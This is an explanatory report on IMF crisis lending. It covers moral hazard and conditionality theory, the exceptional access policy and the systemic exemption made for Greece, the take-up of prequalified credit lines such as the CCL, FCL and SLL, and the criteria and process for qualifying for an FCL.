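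### When ordinary conditions are enough

*A Theory of International Crisis Lending and IMF Conditionality* (Zettelmeyer, Ostry and Jeanne, 2008) uses a related model to show what each kind of condition can do. Ordinary ex post conditions commit a government to resolving the crisis, which encourages private lenders to return and ensures that the IMF is repaid. These conditions are enough if the government also weighs the costs of a crisis properly beforehand.

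There are two exceptions. The first is contagion, in which one country's crisis spreads to others. A government has little reason to spend money and political capital on protecting its neighbours, so it does too little to prevent a crisis. The prospect of an IMF loan can make this worse. The second is when a government cares less about a future crisis than its citizens do. In both cases the harm comes from choices made before the country asks for help. Zettelmeyer and colleagues conclude that the IMF can avoid moral hazard by making its loans depend on earlier efforts at prevention.

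Conditions set after a crisis can also discourage carelessness if they are demanding enough. In Giulio Federico's *IMF Conditionality* (2001), a crisis begins when foreign investors suddenly demand their money back. The IMF lends in return for reforms that raise output enough for the country to repay, which works as long as the capital outflow is not too large. If the IMF insists on so much reform that the country ends up no better off than without the loan, the prospect of a rescue gives the country no reason to relax its efforts to prevent a crisis. Moral hazard arises only if the IMF cannot hold to such strict terms.

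The IMF's record of waivers and postponed reforms suggests that it often cannot enforce conditions set after a crisis begins (ex post conditions). Federico shows that conditions set beforehand (ex ante conditions) are then the only remedy for moral hazard. The IMF would promise a larger loan in a crisis to countries that had made more effort to prevent one. But this may weaken its ability to protect its money once the crisis has begun. Federico suggests that the IMF may therefore have an institutional bias towards ex post conditions, which protect the lender, even where ex ante conditions would do more to prevent crises.

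Chami, Sharma and Shim (2004), in *A Model of the IMF as a Coinsurance Arrangement*, look more closely at timing. They start with two countries that insure each other against a loss of income. If the risk is pure bad luck, the best arrangement is to share the loss equally. If a country can reduce the risk by its own efforts, insurance weakens those efforts, and the best payment is smaller but still greater than zero. Some moral hazard may therefore be worth accepting.

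They then introduce a lender that cares about its borrowers as well as its own money, and that can see how an economy performs but not how hard the government is trying. If the lender decides on a loan only after a crisis has begun, it faces two difficulties:

- In the Samaritan's dilemma, a country knows that a caring lender will help it in a crisis, so it does less to avoid one.
- In King Lear's dilemma, named after the king who gave away his kingdom too early, the lender pays the first instalment before the country decides how hard to work at recovery. Having handed over the money, it has less influence on that decision.

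A contract agreed before a crisis fixes the first instalment and makes the second depend on results, so a country that recovers receives more than one that does not. Chami and colleagues find that such a contract tends to draw more effort from a country, both to avoid a crisis and to escape from one. However, once a crisis arrives, the lender and the country may both want to renegotiate. The researchers ask how anyone could enforce the original terms but do not answer the question.

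This result supports setting the terms early, but not every feature of the Flexible Credit Line (FCL). The contract in the model still ties the second payment to performance. An FCL does not, which makes it the purest form of King Lear's dilemma. The IMF relies on the entry test to select governments that will manage the money well without being told to.

The arguments of Federico and of Chami and colleagues both depend on the lender keeping its word. Ex post conditions prevent moral hazard if the IMF can be strict with a country in crisis, and ex ante contracts do so if it can resist rewriting them. Both arguments rest on theoretical models, which do not show which promise the IMF would find easier to keep. The IMF's rules for very large loans provide some evidence.

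### The IMF tries to limit its own discretion

The IMF calls a loan above its normal borrowing limits "exceptional access". Between 2002 and 2023 it completed 38 such arrangements. They made up about a third of its regular non-concessional arrangements but 82 percent of the money paid out. The count excludes FCLs because they have their own entry test.

Before 2002 the IMF made these loans case by case. Starting with Mexico in 1995, it approved 11 under a clause for "exceptional circumstances", a term it had never defined, or under a special facility with no upper limit. Arora and colleagues write that this raised worries that private creditors might lend recklessly if they expected a rescue, and that powerful members might press the IMF to support a country that had no hope of repaying its debts.

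In September 2002 the Executive Board responded with four criteria for a country in a crisis caused by capital leaving:

- It has an exceptional need that a loan within the normal limits cannot meet.
- There is a high probability that its debt will remain sustainable, which broadly means that it can keep paying under realistic policies.
- It has good prospects of borrowing from private markets again while the IMF's loan is outstanding.
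- Its programme has a reasonably strong prospect of success, given its political and institutional capacity to carry it out.

IMF staff apply these criteria when a country asks for help, so they are not prequalification. But they are a useful test of whether a lender's refusal can be believed, because the IMF specified in advance when it would not lend on this scale. One stated aim was to shape what countries and markets expected. The debt criterion mattered most for this purpose. If a country could not meet it, its creditors would have to accept a restructuring, meaning later or smaller payments, before the IMF made a very large loan.

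The IMF kept the exceptional circumstances clause, which let it make exceptions to its rules. It used the clause for seven of the 19 very large loans it approved between early 2003 and 2009. Argentina received one of them in September 2003 while restructuring its debt, although it did not meet the criteria on debt and market access.

In 2009 the Board extended the criteria to all kinds of balance-of-payments crisis, and the clause effectively stopped applying. For the first time, every country seeking exceptional access had to meet all four criteria. The Board also made the debt criterion easier to meet by letting staff take into account budget measures and debt restructuring that a government had promised but not yet carried out.

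### Greece, 2010

Greece tested the new rule within about a year, when it needed a loan of SDR 26.4 billion, or 3,212 percent of its quota. Staff could not say with high probability that its debt was sustainable, so under the rule the IMF should have refused the loan or required a debt restructuring. But the euro area had no rescue fund to stop a panic from spreading, and the Board feared the consequences for other countries.

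The Board approved the Greek loan and changed the rule in the same decision. Under what became known as the systemic exemption, a country could now borrow without meeting the usual debt standard if refusing the loan might cause serious damage internationally. Staff had proposed the exemption in their report on the loan instead of a separate policy paper, and many directors had little opportunity to consider it. The IMF used it again for Ireland, Portugal and a second Greek loan in 2012, but never outside the euro area.

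The IMF may have been right to lend. Nobody can know what would have happened if Greece had defaulted in May 2010, and a rule that requires a lender to set off a wider crisis is hard to defend. But other large borrowers and their creditors could easily conclude that the IMF would lend to them too if their default threatened a wider crisis.

The case also exposes a difficulty in the theory. Zettelmeyer and colleagues treat contagion as one of the main reasons to set conditions in advance, but it is also the reason refusal was not believable in 2010. A government whose failure would harm many others has too little incentive to be careful, and that harm also makes it the hardest borrower to turn away.

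Despite the lending, Greece had to restructure its debt as part of its 2012 programme. By 2016 the IMF had concluded that the exemption was an unreliable way to prevent contagion and could worsen moral hazard. It could also delay a solution to a country's debt problem and deter private lenders, who expect the IMF to be repaid before them.

The IMF abolished the exemption but did not return to the 2002 standard. It created what it calls a grey zone for debt that is probably sustainable, but not with high probability. A country in this zone can still receive a very large loan if money from other sources makes its debt safer and gives the IMF better protection. For example, private creditors can agree to be repaid later without reducing the amount owed.

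| Year | Debt standard for a very large loan |
|---|---|
| 2002 | High probability that debt is sustainable under existing policies |
| 2009 | High probability, counting promised budget measures and debt restructuring |
| 2010 | As in 2009, with an exemption where refusal could cause serious international damage |
| 2016 | Exemption abolished; grey-zone borrowers can qualify if other financing improves debt sustainability and protects the IMF |

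There is a reasonable case for the grey zone, because debt forecasts are uncertain and forcing a country into a deep restructuring it may not need is costly. But Arora and colleagues note that the changes since 2002 can be seen as weakening the safeguard. A country whose debt is unsustainable must restore its debt to the high-probability standard, while one in the grey zone may never have to reach it. By July 2023 the IMF had used the grey zone for very large loans only to Argentina and Egypt, and no country had used the option of delaying repayments to private creditors.

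### Can the IMF refuse now?

The IMF's evaluators reviewed the whole policy in 2024 and found it better than the case-by-case approach, because it made staff, management and the Board consider the main risks systematically. But only the debt criterion set a clearly higher standard than for an ordinary loan. *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Montiel, Cohen-Setton and Li, 2024), a background paper for the evaluation, found that only five of the 38 programmes included debt restructuring, although worries about debt were widespread in the programme documents.

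Optimistic forecasts can also make a criterion easier to meet. If staff forecast faster growth, debt looks more sustainable, and the country can borrow without asking its creditors for concessions. The IMF's forecasts for growth and budgets were more overoptimistic in the very large programmes than in ordinary ones. Many people inside and outside the IMF suspected staff of working backwards from the decision to lend. Arora and colleagues found no direct evidence of this, and concluded that staff and management believed the criteria were met when they took a programme to the Board. But they did find strong pressure on staff in high-stakes cases. Staff were sharply divided over whether the criteria were met for Greece in 2010 and for Argentina in 2018, which received the largest loan in the IMF's history. In both cases, management decided in favour of lending.

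Most staff thought the criteria were not enough to protect the IMF from pressure to lend in doubtful cases. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a rule can be too weak if uncertain judgements tend to go the same way.

The IMF can stop payments during a crisis, however. It interrupted programmes for Greece in 2013, Ukraine in 2014 and Argentina in 2019 after staff found that the country no longer met at least one criterion. Ukraine received a new and slightly larger arrangement in 2015, this time with debt restructuring, which is roughly how the rule is meant to work. Argentina received another very large loan in 2022. Creditors therefore have reason to expect the IMF to lend again after it stops.

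It is harder to judge how often the IMF refuses at the start, because its regional departments keep no systematic record of countries that asked for a very large loan and did not get one. We cannot estimate anything like the q in the banker example from the 38 approved programmes alone. Among countries with similar needs, smaller and poorer ones were less likely to receive exceptional access, but the evaluators could not tell whether this was unequal treatment. If the pattern arose because the IMF is more willing to refuse small countries, then refusal is most believable where failure would do the least damage to others.

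The IMF can also avoid refusing a loan by raising the normal limits, so that the loan no longer counts as exceptional. It temporarily raised them in March 2023, from 145 to 200 percent of quota a year and from 435 to 600 percent in total. An increase was reasonable because quotas had not kept up with the growth of emerging economies. But it also meant that some programmes no longer had to meet the four criteria.

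### An open exception or a firm limit

The evaluators proposed that the IMF consider bringing back an exceptional circumstances clause for rare cases. The Board could then lend to a country that failed a criterion, but only if a majority of directors openly approved the exception with the risks set out before them. This would be more honest than stretching the criteria so that the country passed, and it might keep the criteria meaningful for other countries. However, a large country's creditors would know about the exception in advance and could lend on the assumption that the IMF would use it.

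Sean Hagan, the IMF's former general counsel, calls the proposal "very problematic". In *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2025), he suggests setting firm limits in advance on how much a country in the grey zone can borrow. In the banker example, such a limit would reduce the share of the debt that a rescue covers. It could discourage risk even if creditors were sure that the IMF would lend something, and the IMF could keep its word without abandoning a country completely.

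A limit on lending also has to be believable. In 2002 the IMF decided against a ceiling on its very large regular loans because it wanted to be free to respond to crises. In 2009 it capped exceptional lending from its fund for poor countries, when that fund had relatively little money, but it removed the caps in 2021.

The Board discussed the evaluation in December 2024 and took a more favourable view of the policy than Hagan did. *The Chair's Summing Up* (IMF 2024) reports that directors thought the IMF had sought a generally good balance between rules and flexibility, and that most were open to considering the clause at the next full review of the policy. In its follow-up plan, the IMF planned to complete most of its other responses by the 2026 annual meetings, but expected the full review to take longer.

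## Why did the first prequalified lines find so few takers?

Prequalification can discourage risk only if governments want to qualify. The IMF opened its first prequalified line in 1999 and closed it four years later, and no country ever used it. A second lasted only a few months. A third attracted countries, but a fourth, with the same entry standard, has had only one user, for three months.

### A plan to lend only to countries that qualified

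The boldest plan for prequalification came from outside the IMF, in the March 2000 report of a commission chaired by the economist Allan Meltzer. The US Congress had set up the commission in 1998 to review US policy towards the IMF and other international lenders, when it approved $18 billion of extra funding for the IMF.

The commission's own summary appears in USINFO's *Congress' Advisory Group Calls for IMF/World Bank Reforms* (2000). It wanted the IMF to lend only to solvent governments, for short periods, when private markets had closed to them. A country would normally have to meet preconditions before the crisis. The commission named four:

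- Foreign banks can enter and operate freely, so that politicians have less power to steer local banks towards favoured projects.
- The government regularly publishes when its debts and the debts it guarantees fall due.
- Commercial banks hold enough capital.
- The budget meets a standard set by the IMF, so that its loans do not prop up irresponsible spending.

Countries would have five years to adapt. Loans would last no more than 120 days, could be renewed once, and would cost more than the government had recently paid in the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reform and the International Financial Institutions Advisory Commission*. In return, the IMF would drop the long lists of conditions it attached to its loans.

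The commission allowed an exception for crises that threatened the global economy, so the creditors of a large country could still have expected a rescue. The IMF later made a similar exception for Greece.

The report passed by eight votes to three, and four of the 11 members signed a dissent. The dissenters agreed that developing countries needed stricter banking rules and that the IMF should leave development work to the development banks. But they thought the preconditions and the harsh loan terms could make the financial system less stable. This is a serious objection, because a country that missed one precondition might have to default in a crisis it could have survived with a loan.

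The plan would have given almost any country that might need help a strong reason to qualify, but the IMF did not adopt it. A strong country that stays out of the IMF's own prequalified lines loses much less than it would have under the plan, because it can still ask for an ordinary loan.

### The Contingent Credit Line

The IMF already had a prequalified line when the commission reported. In 1994 the Board had discussed quick loans without conditions for well-run countries under pressure from markets. It rejected the idea, partly because directors doubted that anyone could tell when markets had misjudged a country. The Asian financial crisis followed, and then Russia's default in August 1998, which hurt almost every emerging economy. In 1999 the IMF created the Contingent Credit Line (CCL) for countries that had sound policies but might suffer from a crisis elsewhere.

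The IMF's *Review of Contingent Credit Lines* (2003) lists the tests a country had to pass to qualify. Its policies had to be unlikely to create a need for IMF money, and it could not already be in the kind of trouble the line was meant for. It needed a positive Article IV consultation and favourable assessments since then. It also had to meet international standards for publishing data, stay on good terms with private creditors, manage its debts and reserves well, and submit a quantified economic programme.

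Passing these tests did not guarantee the money. Suppose a country had a CCL, normally worth 300 to 500 percent of its quota, and investors began to pull out because of a crisis in a neighboring country. The country would have to ask for an activation review. Staff would write a report, and the Board would meet to decide whether the trouble was largely beyond the country's control and came mainly from events abroad. If so, the country could normally draw a third of the total. A further review would then set the timing and conditions for the other two-thirds, much as under an ordinary loan, so most of the money in the first "prequalified" line still came with ex post conditions.

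No country applied, so the IMF relaxed the terms in November 2000. It dropped performance criteria and benchmarks for the period before a crisis and no longer required the activation review to confirm that the country had carried out its programme. It also cut the initial surcharge on the interest rate from 3 percentage points to 1.5 and lowered the fee for holding a large line.

To find users, IMF staff then assessed 15 countries in depth, judged seven potentially eligible at one time or another, and opened discussions with them. Two strong candidates were interested but had reservations. Three other countries asked whether they could join but did not meet the standard.

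Mexico came closest to applying for the CCL but decided against it, partly because it feared that the line would push its currency up further. This suggests that Mexico expected investors to welcome the news rather than attach a stigma to it.

### Why strong countries stayed away

Most of the officials and investors IMF staff consulted were more worried about how markets would react. They described an "entry problem". The IMF formally assessed a country only when the country asked for a CCL, so an application could make investors wonder what the government knew that they did not. A country also risked being associated with weaker users of the line.

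The "exit problem" was that losing the line might do more harm than never having had it. Investors would probably see a loss of eligibility as a sign of worse policies and charge the government more to borrow. Some countries feared the same reaction if they chose not to renew. The criteria were fairly general, so investors could not easily predict a disqualification. A country later lost access to a different line, which gave some evidence about whether these fears were justified.

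The activation review made the CCL less useful as insurance, because a country could pay for the line and keep to good policies, and the Board could still disagree with it about the cause of a crisis. Guillermo Ortiz, governor of Mexico's central bank, proposed in 2002 that the line should also cover temporary falls in export prices and trouble in rich countries' financial markets. He also wanted clearer criteria, a lower fee and a term of more than one year.

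Meanwhile, the likely users needed the line less. Many had built up reserves or let their exchange rates float, and some expected investors to take their upcoming European Union membership as a sufficient sign of good policy. Investors had also become better at telling one emerging economy from another. The first drawing would have increased reserves by an average of almost 12 percent for four of the seven potentially eligible countries, and by between 3 and 20 percent for the other three.

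Countries could also expect help without qualifying. The IMF's *Completion of the Review of the Contingent Credit Lines* (2003) notes that the IMF could already lend quickly under its existing arrangements. In 1997, for example, South Korea's problems became acute in the second half of November, and the Board approved a loan on 4 December. Staff thought this flexibility was "no doubt one reason why the CCL has not been used". As in the banker example, the prospect of help without qualifying weakened the reason to qualify. For a strong government, the CCL mainly offered faster and more certain access to help it could probably get anyway.

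### Should the IMF publish a list?

The IMF considered assessing likely users regularly and publishing the names of those that qualified. A country could then qualify without having to apply and reveal that it was worried. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other financial firms, supported public prequalification with automatic access to the money.

A list would have eased the entry problem but made the exit problem worse. Investors might move money away from countries that the IMF left off or removed. To limit the damage, the IMF would have to remove a country early, before markets noticed that its policies had worsened, but the removal might start the outflow. Staff also expected pressure to add countries that had nearly qualified and to keep those that no longer did. If the IMF gave in, investors would soon learn little from the list. Many people also did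 not want the IMF to become a credit rating agency.

In late 2002 staff put these options to officials from nine countries, including Chile, Mexico, Germany and the United States. Many thought that the drawbacks of a public list outweighed the benefits. At a separate meeting, bankers and rating agencies were more favourable, because a list would reduce surprises, though they too warned about political pressure.

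Staff also considered purely numerical criteria, which would have let investors predict the IMF's decisions and left no room for lobbying. They decided against them because countries differ too much and some important qualities, such as the strength of institutions, are hard to quantify. The IMF would still have to use some discretion, which would leave some uncertainty about who would qualify.

Extending the CCL required 85 percent of the Board's votes. There was not enough support, so the IMF let it expire on 30 November 2003 (IMF 2003). Staff suggested that its standards might have encouraged some countries to improve their policies even though no country used it, but they gave no evidence.

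### What changed in 2009

The IMF tried again in 2008 with the Short-Term Liquidity Facility, also for countries with strong policies, but no country used it. A country could borrow up to 500 percent of its quota with no conditions afterwards, but had to repay within nine months. It also could not use the facility as a precaution, so it had to wait to ask until it needed the money, which is when asking looks worst.

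The IMF (2009) replaced this facility with the Flexible Credit Line (FCL) on 24 March 2009. The new line had no cap, and countries could hold it as insurance and take between three and a quarter and five years to repay. They could use the money for any balance-of-payments problem, not just contagion, and the Board would not first review who was to blame. At that time a country could choose a six-month line, or a 12-month line with an eligibility check halfway through. Countries did not have to strictly meet every criterion, since strengths in some areas could make up for weaknesses in others.

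Mexico, Poland and Colombia all obtained an FCL in 2009. The FCL's terms removed several objections to the CCL, including Ortiz's complaint that it covered too few kinds of shock. The IMF explains in a question-and-answer document, *Reforms of Lending and Conditionality Frameworks*, that the design reflected suggestions from potential users. The IMF had designed its 2008 facility before the worst of the financial collapse, and emerging economies had then asked for something better.

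Circumstances had also changed. The crisis had started in rich countries, so a government could seek protection from it without admitting to bad policies. Most countries that took a new FCL or its sister line had relatively high borrowing costs at the time. Mexico had worried in 2002 that its currency was too strong, but a line that attracted money was probably more welcome during a global panic.

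The terms and the need for insurance changed together, so we cannot say exactly how much each contributed. The failure of the 2008 facility suggests that a severe crisis was not enough to create demand for a badly designed line. But this evidence is weak, because the facility existed for only a few months and the US Federal Reserve gave some large emerging economies swap lines during the same crisis, which let one central bank obtain another's currency.

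Even with better terms, the FCL attracted few countries. The IMF noted in a 2011 review that few members had taken one of its new lines, although it had designed them partly to reduce stigma. Two FCLs were in place before the pandemic and five by September 2023, held by Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Morocco and Peru. Poland had given up its line, so six countries in total had used the FCL in 14 years.

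### The Short-term Liquidity Line as a test

In 2017 IMF staff proposed a smaller line, modelled on central bank swap lines, for strong countries facing brief outflows of capital. Most of the Board supported it, but the votes again fell short of the required 85 percent. According to Yale New Bagehot's *International Monetary Fund*, a case study of the line that eventually followed, some directors disliked letting a central bank sign without its finance ministry, or wanted clearer expectations about when countries would leave the line. Others worried that a failed application would stigmatize a country.

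The Board adopted a nearly identical design as the Short-term Liquidity Line (SLL) in April 2020, when the pandemic had left many countries in urgent need of dollars. Applications would be confidential. The IMF could also offer the line to a country that had not asked for it, which should have made the entry problem much smaller. Early estimates were that 10 to 20 countries might use it.

| | CCL | 2008 facility | FCL at its launch | SLL |
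|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1999 | 2008 | 2009 | 2020 |
| Borrowing limit, as a share of quota | Normally 300–500% | 500% | No fixed cap | 145%, later 200% |
| Problems covered | Contagion from other countries | Disruption in external markets | Any balance-of-payments problem | Moderate, short-term capital outflows |
| Available as insurance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to repay | 1 to 2½ years | Up to 9 months | 3¼ to 5 years | 12 months |
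| Users | None | None | Mexico, Poland and Colombia in 2009 | Chile |

Only Chile took the SLL. In May 2020 it had obtained an FCL of $23.9 billion, its first IMF arrangement in 30 years, which it never drew on. When that line ended in May 2022, the economy had recovered and Chile moved to an SLL of $3.5 billion. The price of copper, its main export, then fell sharply. In August Chile cancelled the SLL and took a new FCL of $18.5 billion.

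In 2023 the IMF raised the limit and made clear that a country could hold an SLL and an FCL together. No country came forward, although staff later cautioned that the final guidance on the reforms had been available only since early 2025.

The IMF's *2025 Review of the Short-Term Liquidity Line* explains why so few countries have used the SLL. For the same entry standard, the FCL offers more money and more time to repay, covers more kinds of trouble, and is better known to investors. The SLL is revolving and somewhat cheaper, but staff found that potential users did not think these advantages made up for its limits. Its shorter repayment period is a problem because a government cannot know at the start of a crisis whether it will be over within a year.

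The SLL may also have been too small. IMF staff studied outflows of portfolio investment from countries that might qualify and found that the new limit would have covered nearly 60 percent of the episodes, which they took as a sign that the line could be useful. But governments usually buy insurance for the worst cases, and in about four in ten episodes the outflow exceeded the limit.

Staff considered extending the line until October 2028 so the Board could decide its future in a wider review. They dropped the idea, which would also have needed 85 percent of the votes. Qualified countries can still apply until the line lapses on 14 April 2027.

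The SLL's failure is weak evidence of stigma, because its main alternative was another IMF line. A country worried about being associated with the IMF would have avoided both. Chile was willing to use either, and switched when it needed more cover.

### Stigma or better alternatives?

Stigma could still explain why so few countries hold any of these lines. IMF staff accept that it persists among rich countries, large emerging economies with ample reserves, and countries with a difficult history of borrowing from the IMF. Alternatively, most countries strong enough to qualify may already have enough protection.

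The world's total protection against currency crises grew from about $12 trillion in 2010 to $18.6 trillion in 2021. Around $15 trillion of the 2021 total was countries' own reserves, while swap lines, regional funds and the IMF each provided between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion. So for most countries, the main alternative to an IMF line is their own reserves. Few emerging economies have swap lines with the major central banks, which decide whom to help and whether to renew the lines.

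The location of the IMF's users fits this explanation. At the end of 2022, 93 percent of the IMF's precautionary commitments were to countries in the Americas. The IMF found that emerging economies there had somewhat less protection from other sources, averaging 23 percent of GDP against 27 percent elsewhere. Their regional fund was also small, at 1.3 percent of its members' GDP compared with 4.1 percent for funds in other regions. They were somewhat more open to foreign capital flows too, which increases the risk of a sudden outflow.

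These gaps are too small to settle the question. Chile had a swap line with China, access to dollars from the Federal Reserve and $1.3 billion available from the Latin American fund, and it still wanted an IMF line. Other countries may have built up large reserves so that they would never have to ask the IMF for help. If so, their reserves are partly a result of stigma, and the two explanations overlap. IMF staff calculate that holding extra reserves usually costs more than the fee for a credit line, so some governments may be paying more for protection that nobody else can withdraw.

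The Arab Monetary Fund, the BRICS group of large emerging economies, the euro area's rescue fund and an Asian regional arrangement also offer short-term or precautionary credit, and countries have left most of it unused. The Latin American fund is the exception. Low demand among countries that can manage without such lines, or a reluctance to be seen asking any official lender for help, would explain this pattern better than dislike of the IMF in particular.

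For its 2023 review, the IMF surveyed the authorities of 91 countries that might use its precautionary lending, and 26 replied. Their greatest worry about the FCL was how markets would react if the IMF found at the mid-term review that a country no longer qualified. Officials had described this exit problem 20 years earlier. A preference for building up reserves came next, followed by the expectation that users would eventually leave the line. Stigma did not stand out as a main concern.

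The survey probably understates stigma. Almost two-thirds of the respondents were using or had used precautionary arrangements, mostly ordinary SBAs, and governments that avoid the IMF are less likely to answer its survey. Only one of the ten respondents that had never used such an arrangement was interested in doing so. The IMF published average answers for all respondents and for users, but not for the ten non-users.

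## How does a country qualify for a prequalified line, and what does it pay?

A government that wants a Flexible Credit Line (FCL) first asks the IMF privately, either in writing or in conversation with staff or management. Under the IMF's guidance note *Flexible Credit Line and Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2025), staff must keep the request confidential and should encourage the government to do the same. Investors could react badly if they learned that a country had failed to qualify, the same risk that worried potential users of the Contingent Credit Line.

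### From a private request to an open line

Staff first ask what the country needs the money for, whether it plans to draw it, how much it wants and for how long. The IMF's strategy department keeps a database of economic and institutional indicators for these assessments, so staff do not have to send a mission. The team that covers the country then writes a confidential note on whether it qualifies. The strategy department must co-sign the note, so the people who work most closely with the government do not make the assessment alone.

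If management thinks an FCL may be appropriate, it consults the Executive Board at a private, informal meeting. If the country does not qualify, the Board is never told of the request. Directors normally receive a short staff paper a week before the meeting. If news of the request might leak afterward, the IMF can announce that the country is interested and that management intends to recommend approval.

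The government next sends a signed letter, usually from the finance minister and the central bank governor. The letter describes the economy, the government's plans while the line is in place, and how it would respond to a shock. It resembles the letter of intent for a Stand-By Arrangement (SBA), but the IMF does not use it to monitor whether the government keeps its commitments.

The IMF asks for some other assurances before it opens the line:

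- If the latest Article IV consultation, which must be very positive, was more than 12 months ago, the IMF recommends holding a new one first.
- If the request falls close to an election, staff should ask the candidates to confirm that they would keep the same very strong policies. Whoever wins will have access to the whole sum.
- The country must let staff see the latest independent audit of its central bank and discuss it with the auditors.
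- It should agree to publish the staff report. The Managing Director will not generally recommend approval otherwise.

Directors receive the full report two weeks before the formal meeting at which they decide whether to approve the line. Once they approve it, the line is open and the country owes its first fee. In an emergency, directors may get the papers for the informal meeting only two hours in advance, and can hold the formal meeting 48 to 72 hours after receiving the full report.

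Renewing a line is simpler. The IMF can skip the informal meeting if the country applies within three months of the old line's end, has not drawn on that line, has passed its mid-term review, is not in a significantly worse situation, and is not asking for more money. Chile's latest renewal followed soon after an Article IV consultation. Staff completed their report on 20 July 2026, and the Board approved the line on 26 August (IMF, *Request for an Arrangement Under the Flexible Credit Line*, 2026).

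### Nine criteria

IMF staff assess the country against nine criteria. Since 2017, each criterion has had a core indicator, which staff look at before other evidence.

| Criterion | Core indicator |
|---|---|
| A sustainable external position | The IMF's latest assessment finds the position no worse than "moderately weaker" than it should be |
| Capital flows that are mostly private | Public flows make up less than half of the total, on average over three years |
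| Steady access to foreign lenders on good terms | The public sector has borrowed from foreign markets in at least three of the last five years, for a total of at least 50% of quota, and has not lost access in the past 12 months |
| Comfortable reserves | Reserves have averaged more than 100% of the IMF's adequacy measure over three years and have not fallen below 80% in any of them |
| Sound public finances | Public debt is sustainable with high probability |
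| Low and stable inflation | Average inflation has stayed below 10% in each of the past five years |
| A sound financial system | Banks' average capital is above the legal minimum, and the latest Article IV report found no significant solvency risks |
| Effective financial supervision | The latest IMF reports raised no substantial concerns |
| Honest and open data | The country subscribes to the IMF's data standard or has made good progress towards it |

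The IMF's reserve adequacy measure estimates how much foreign money a country could lose in a crisis by adding together fractions of its exports, money supply, short-term foreign debt and other foreign liabilities. A country whose reserves were 120, 95 and 90 percent of this measure in three successive years would pass the reserves test, with an average of almost 102. One with 130, 110 and 75 percent would fail despite its higher average, because the last year is below the 80 percent floor. The IMF chose that floor because, in 22 years of data on emerging economies, it best separated countries that went on to have a currency crisis from those that did not.

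A government that has little debt and rarely needs to borrow abroad could miss the borrowing threshold in the market access test, even though it is a safer borrower than many that pass. IMF staff can therefore accept convincing evidence that it could have borrowed substantial sums if it had wanted to.

The private flows test, by contrast, is harder to pass when the government borrows abroad, because that borrowing counts as a public flow, as do changes in the central bank's reserves. A government therefore has to borrow abroad regularly enough to prove that it can, but not so much that it dominates the country's dealings with foreign investors.

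Four of the indicators (capital flows, market access, reserves and inflation) already cover several years. For the other five criteria, staff review each of the past five years, so a country cannot qualify based on one good year.

Staff also assess the country's institutions. They check whether the government tends to save in good times and support the economy in bad ones, and whether corruption or weak governance would hinder its response to a shock.

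### What changed in 2023

The IMF tightened parts of this assessment in October 2023. The judgement about corruption now draws on a framework that the IMF adopted in 2018 for its regular reviews of all members. The framework covers areas such as budget management, central bank operations and the rule of law. A country is unlikely to qualify if IMF staff conclude that weaknesses in these areas would hamper its response to a shock.

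The assessment of financial supervision now explicitly includes controls on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the standards for these controls and keeps a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps. A country on the list does not automatically fail, since the IMF does not want another organisation to decide who can borrow from it. IMF staff look at why the country was listed and whether the problems concern bank supervision. They can also find a serious problem in a country that is not on the list.

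In another change, IMF reports on renewals and mid-term reviews should now include a table comparing each core indicator with earlier assessments, normally at least two. This should make it easier to notice a gradual decline, in which a country weakens slightly at each review but may look much the same as it did at the last one.

### How far judgement can bend a threshold

The IMF tells its staff not to treat the criteria as a checklist. A significant shortcoming normally rules a country out, but staff can accept one if something else makes up for it, including corrective measures the government has already begun.

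Staff can also use this discretion to decide that a country does not meet a criterion even though it passes the core indicator. For example, inflation may have stayed below 10 percent only because import prices were unusually low, or banks may have enough capital on average while one large bank is close to failure.

More often, critics worry about leniency. For example, if a country's reserves have averaged 90 percent of the adequacy measure, staff may decide that the measure does not suit the country and use others, such as how many months of imports or how much short-term debt the reserves would cover. The choice may be reasonable, but a government that wants to qualify has an interest in using whichever measure makes its reserves look adequate.

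Morocco moved from a Precautionary and Liquidity Line (PLL) to an FCL in 2023 without an investment-grade credit rating or a freely floating currency. The criteria formally require neither. When assessing market access, staff consider credit ratings and the interest rates a government pays, among other things, but the core indicator depends on whether the government has actually borrowed. A managed currency makes the reserves test harder, because the IMF uses larger fractions in the adequacy measure for countries with less flexible exchange rates. Morocco's case shows that the IMF can, within its rules, call a country's policies very strong while rating agencies still consider its debt speculative.

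Chile has a longer record of strong institutions, but its 2026 renewal also required judgement. The government ran a deficit of 2.8 percent of GDP in 2025, 1.8 percentage points more than it had budgeted. IMF staff wrote that its fiscal buffers had shrunk. They estimated that it would need further measures worth about half a percent of GDP to reach its own 2030 target for the structural deficit, which leaves out temporary effects such as unusual copper prices. Inflation had risen to 4.3 percent in June 2026, above the central bank's 3 percent target, mainly because the war in the Middle East had pushed up fuel prices.

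The IMF nevertheless found that Chile met all the criteria. This seems defensible, because central government debt was only 41.5 percent of GDP, inflation was far below 10 percent, and investors still expected inflation to return to target. But Pakistan had to ask for a waiver after a minor breach of its deficit ceiling, while Chile exceeded its budget by a wide margin and did not need one, because an FCL has no deficit ceiling. The IMF judges a prequalified country on its overall record and can overlook a bad year.

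The IMF had already rejected purely numerical criteria for the Contingent Credit Line because countries differ too much. Rigid numbers are also easier to game. For example, a central bank could borrow dollars shortly before an assessment to make its reserves look larger, and staff who could look only at the total would have to pass it.

It is hard to show that the IMF uses its judgement consistently. When the Board discussed the 2023 reforms, directors stressed that staff should treat countries even-handedly. The IMF publishes its reasons for approving a line, so outsiders can compare successful countries with one another, but not with countries that failed, because those requests stay secret even from the Board. Almost nobody would know if staff excused a shortfall in one country and rejected another country for the same shortfall.

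The IMF could publish anonymous figures on refusals, but so few countries apply that people might guess which ones were refused. Secrecy makes governments willing to apply, but it also makes it hard to check whether the IMF treats them equally.

### The PLL: admitting a country with weaknesses

The PLL groups its entry requirements into five areas: the external position and market access, budgets, monetary policy, the financial sector, and data. A country needs to perform strongly in most of them and may have moderate weaknesses in one or two, but it cannot have a serious weakness in any. The nine FCL criteria fall under the same five headings.

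The IMF then directs its ex post conditions at the weak areas. Suppose a country has low inflation, healthy banks, good data and a sound external position, but its budget deficit is too large. It might qualify for a PLL with conditions only on its budget. Under an SBA, the IMF could set conditions in all five areas.

Staff can give a country an FCL despite a weakness if other strengths make up for it, while under a PLL the country must agree to work on the weakness. In practice, the choice between the two lines depends on whether staff consider the weakness moderate or already offset, and two careful assessors could disagree.

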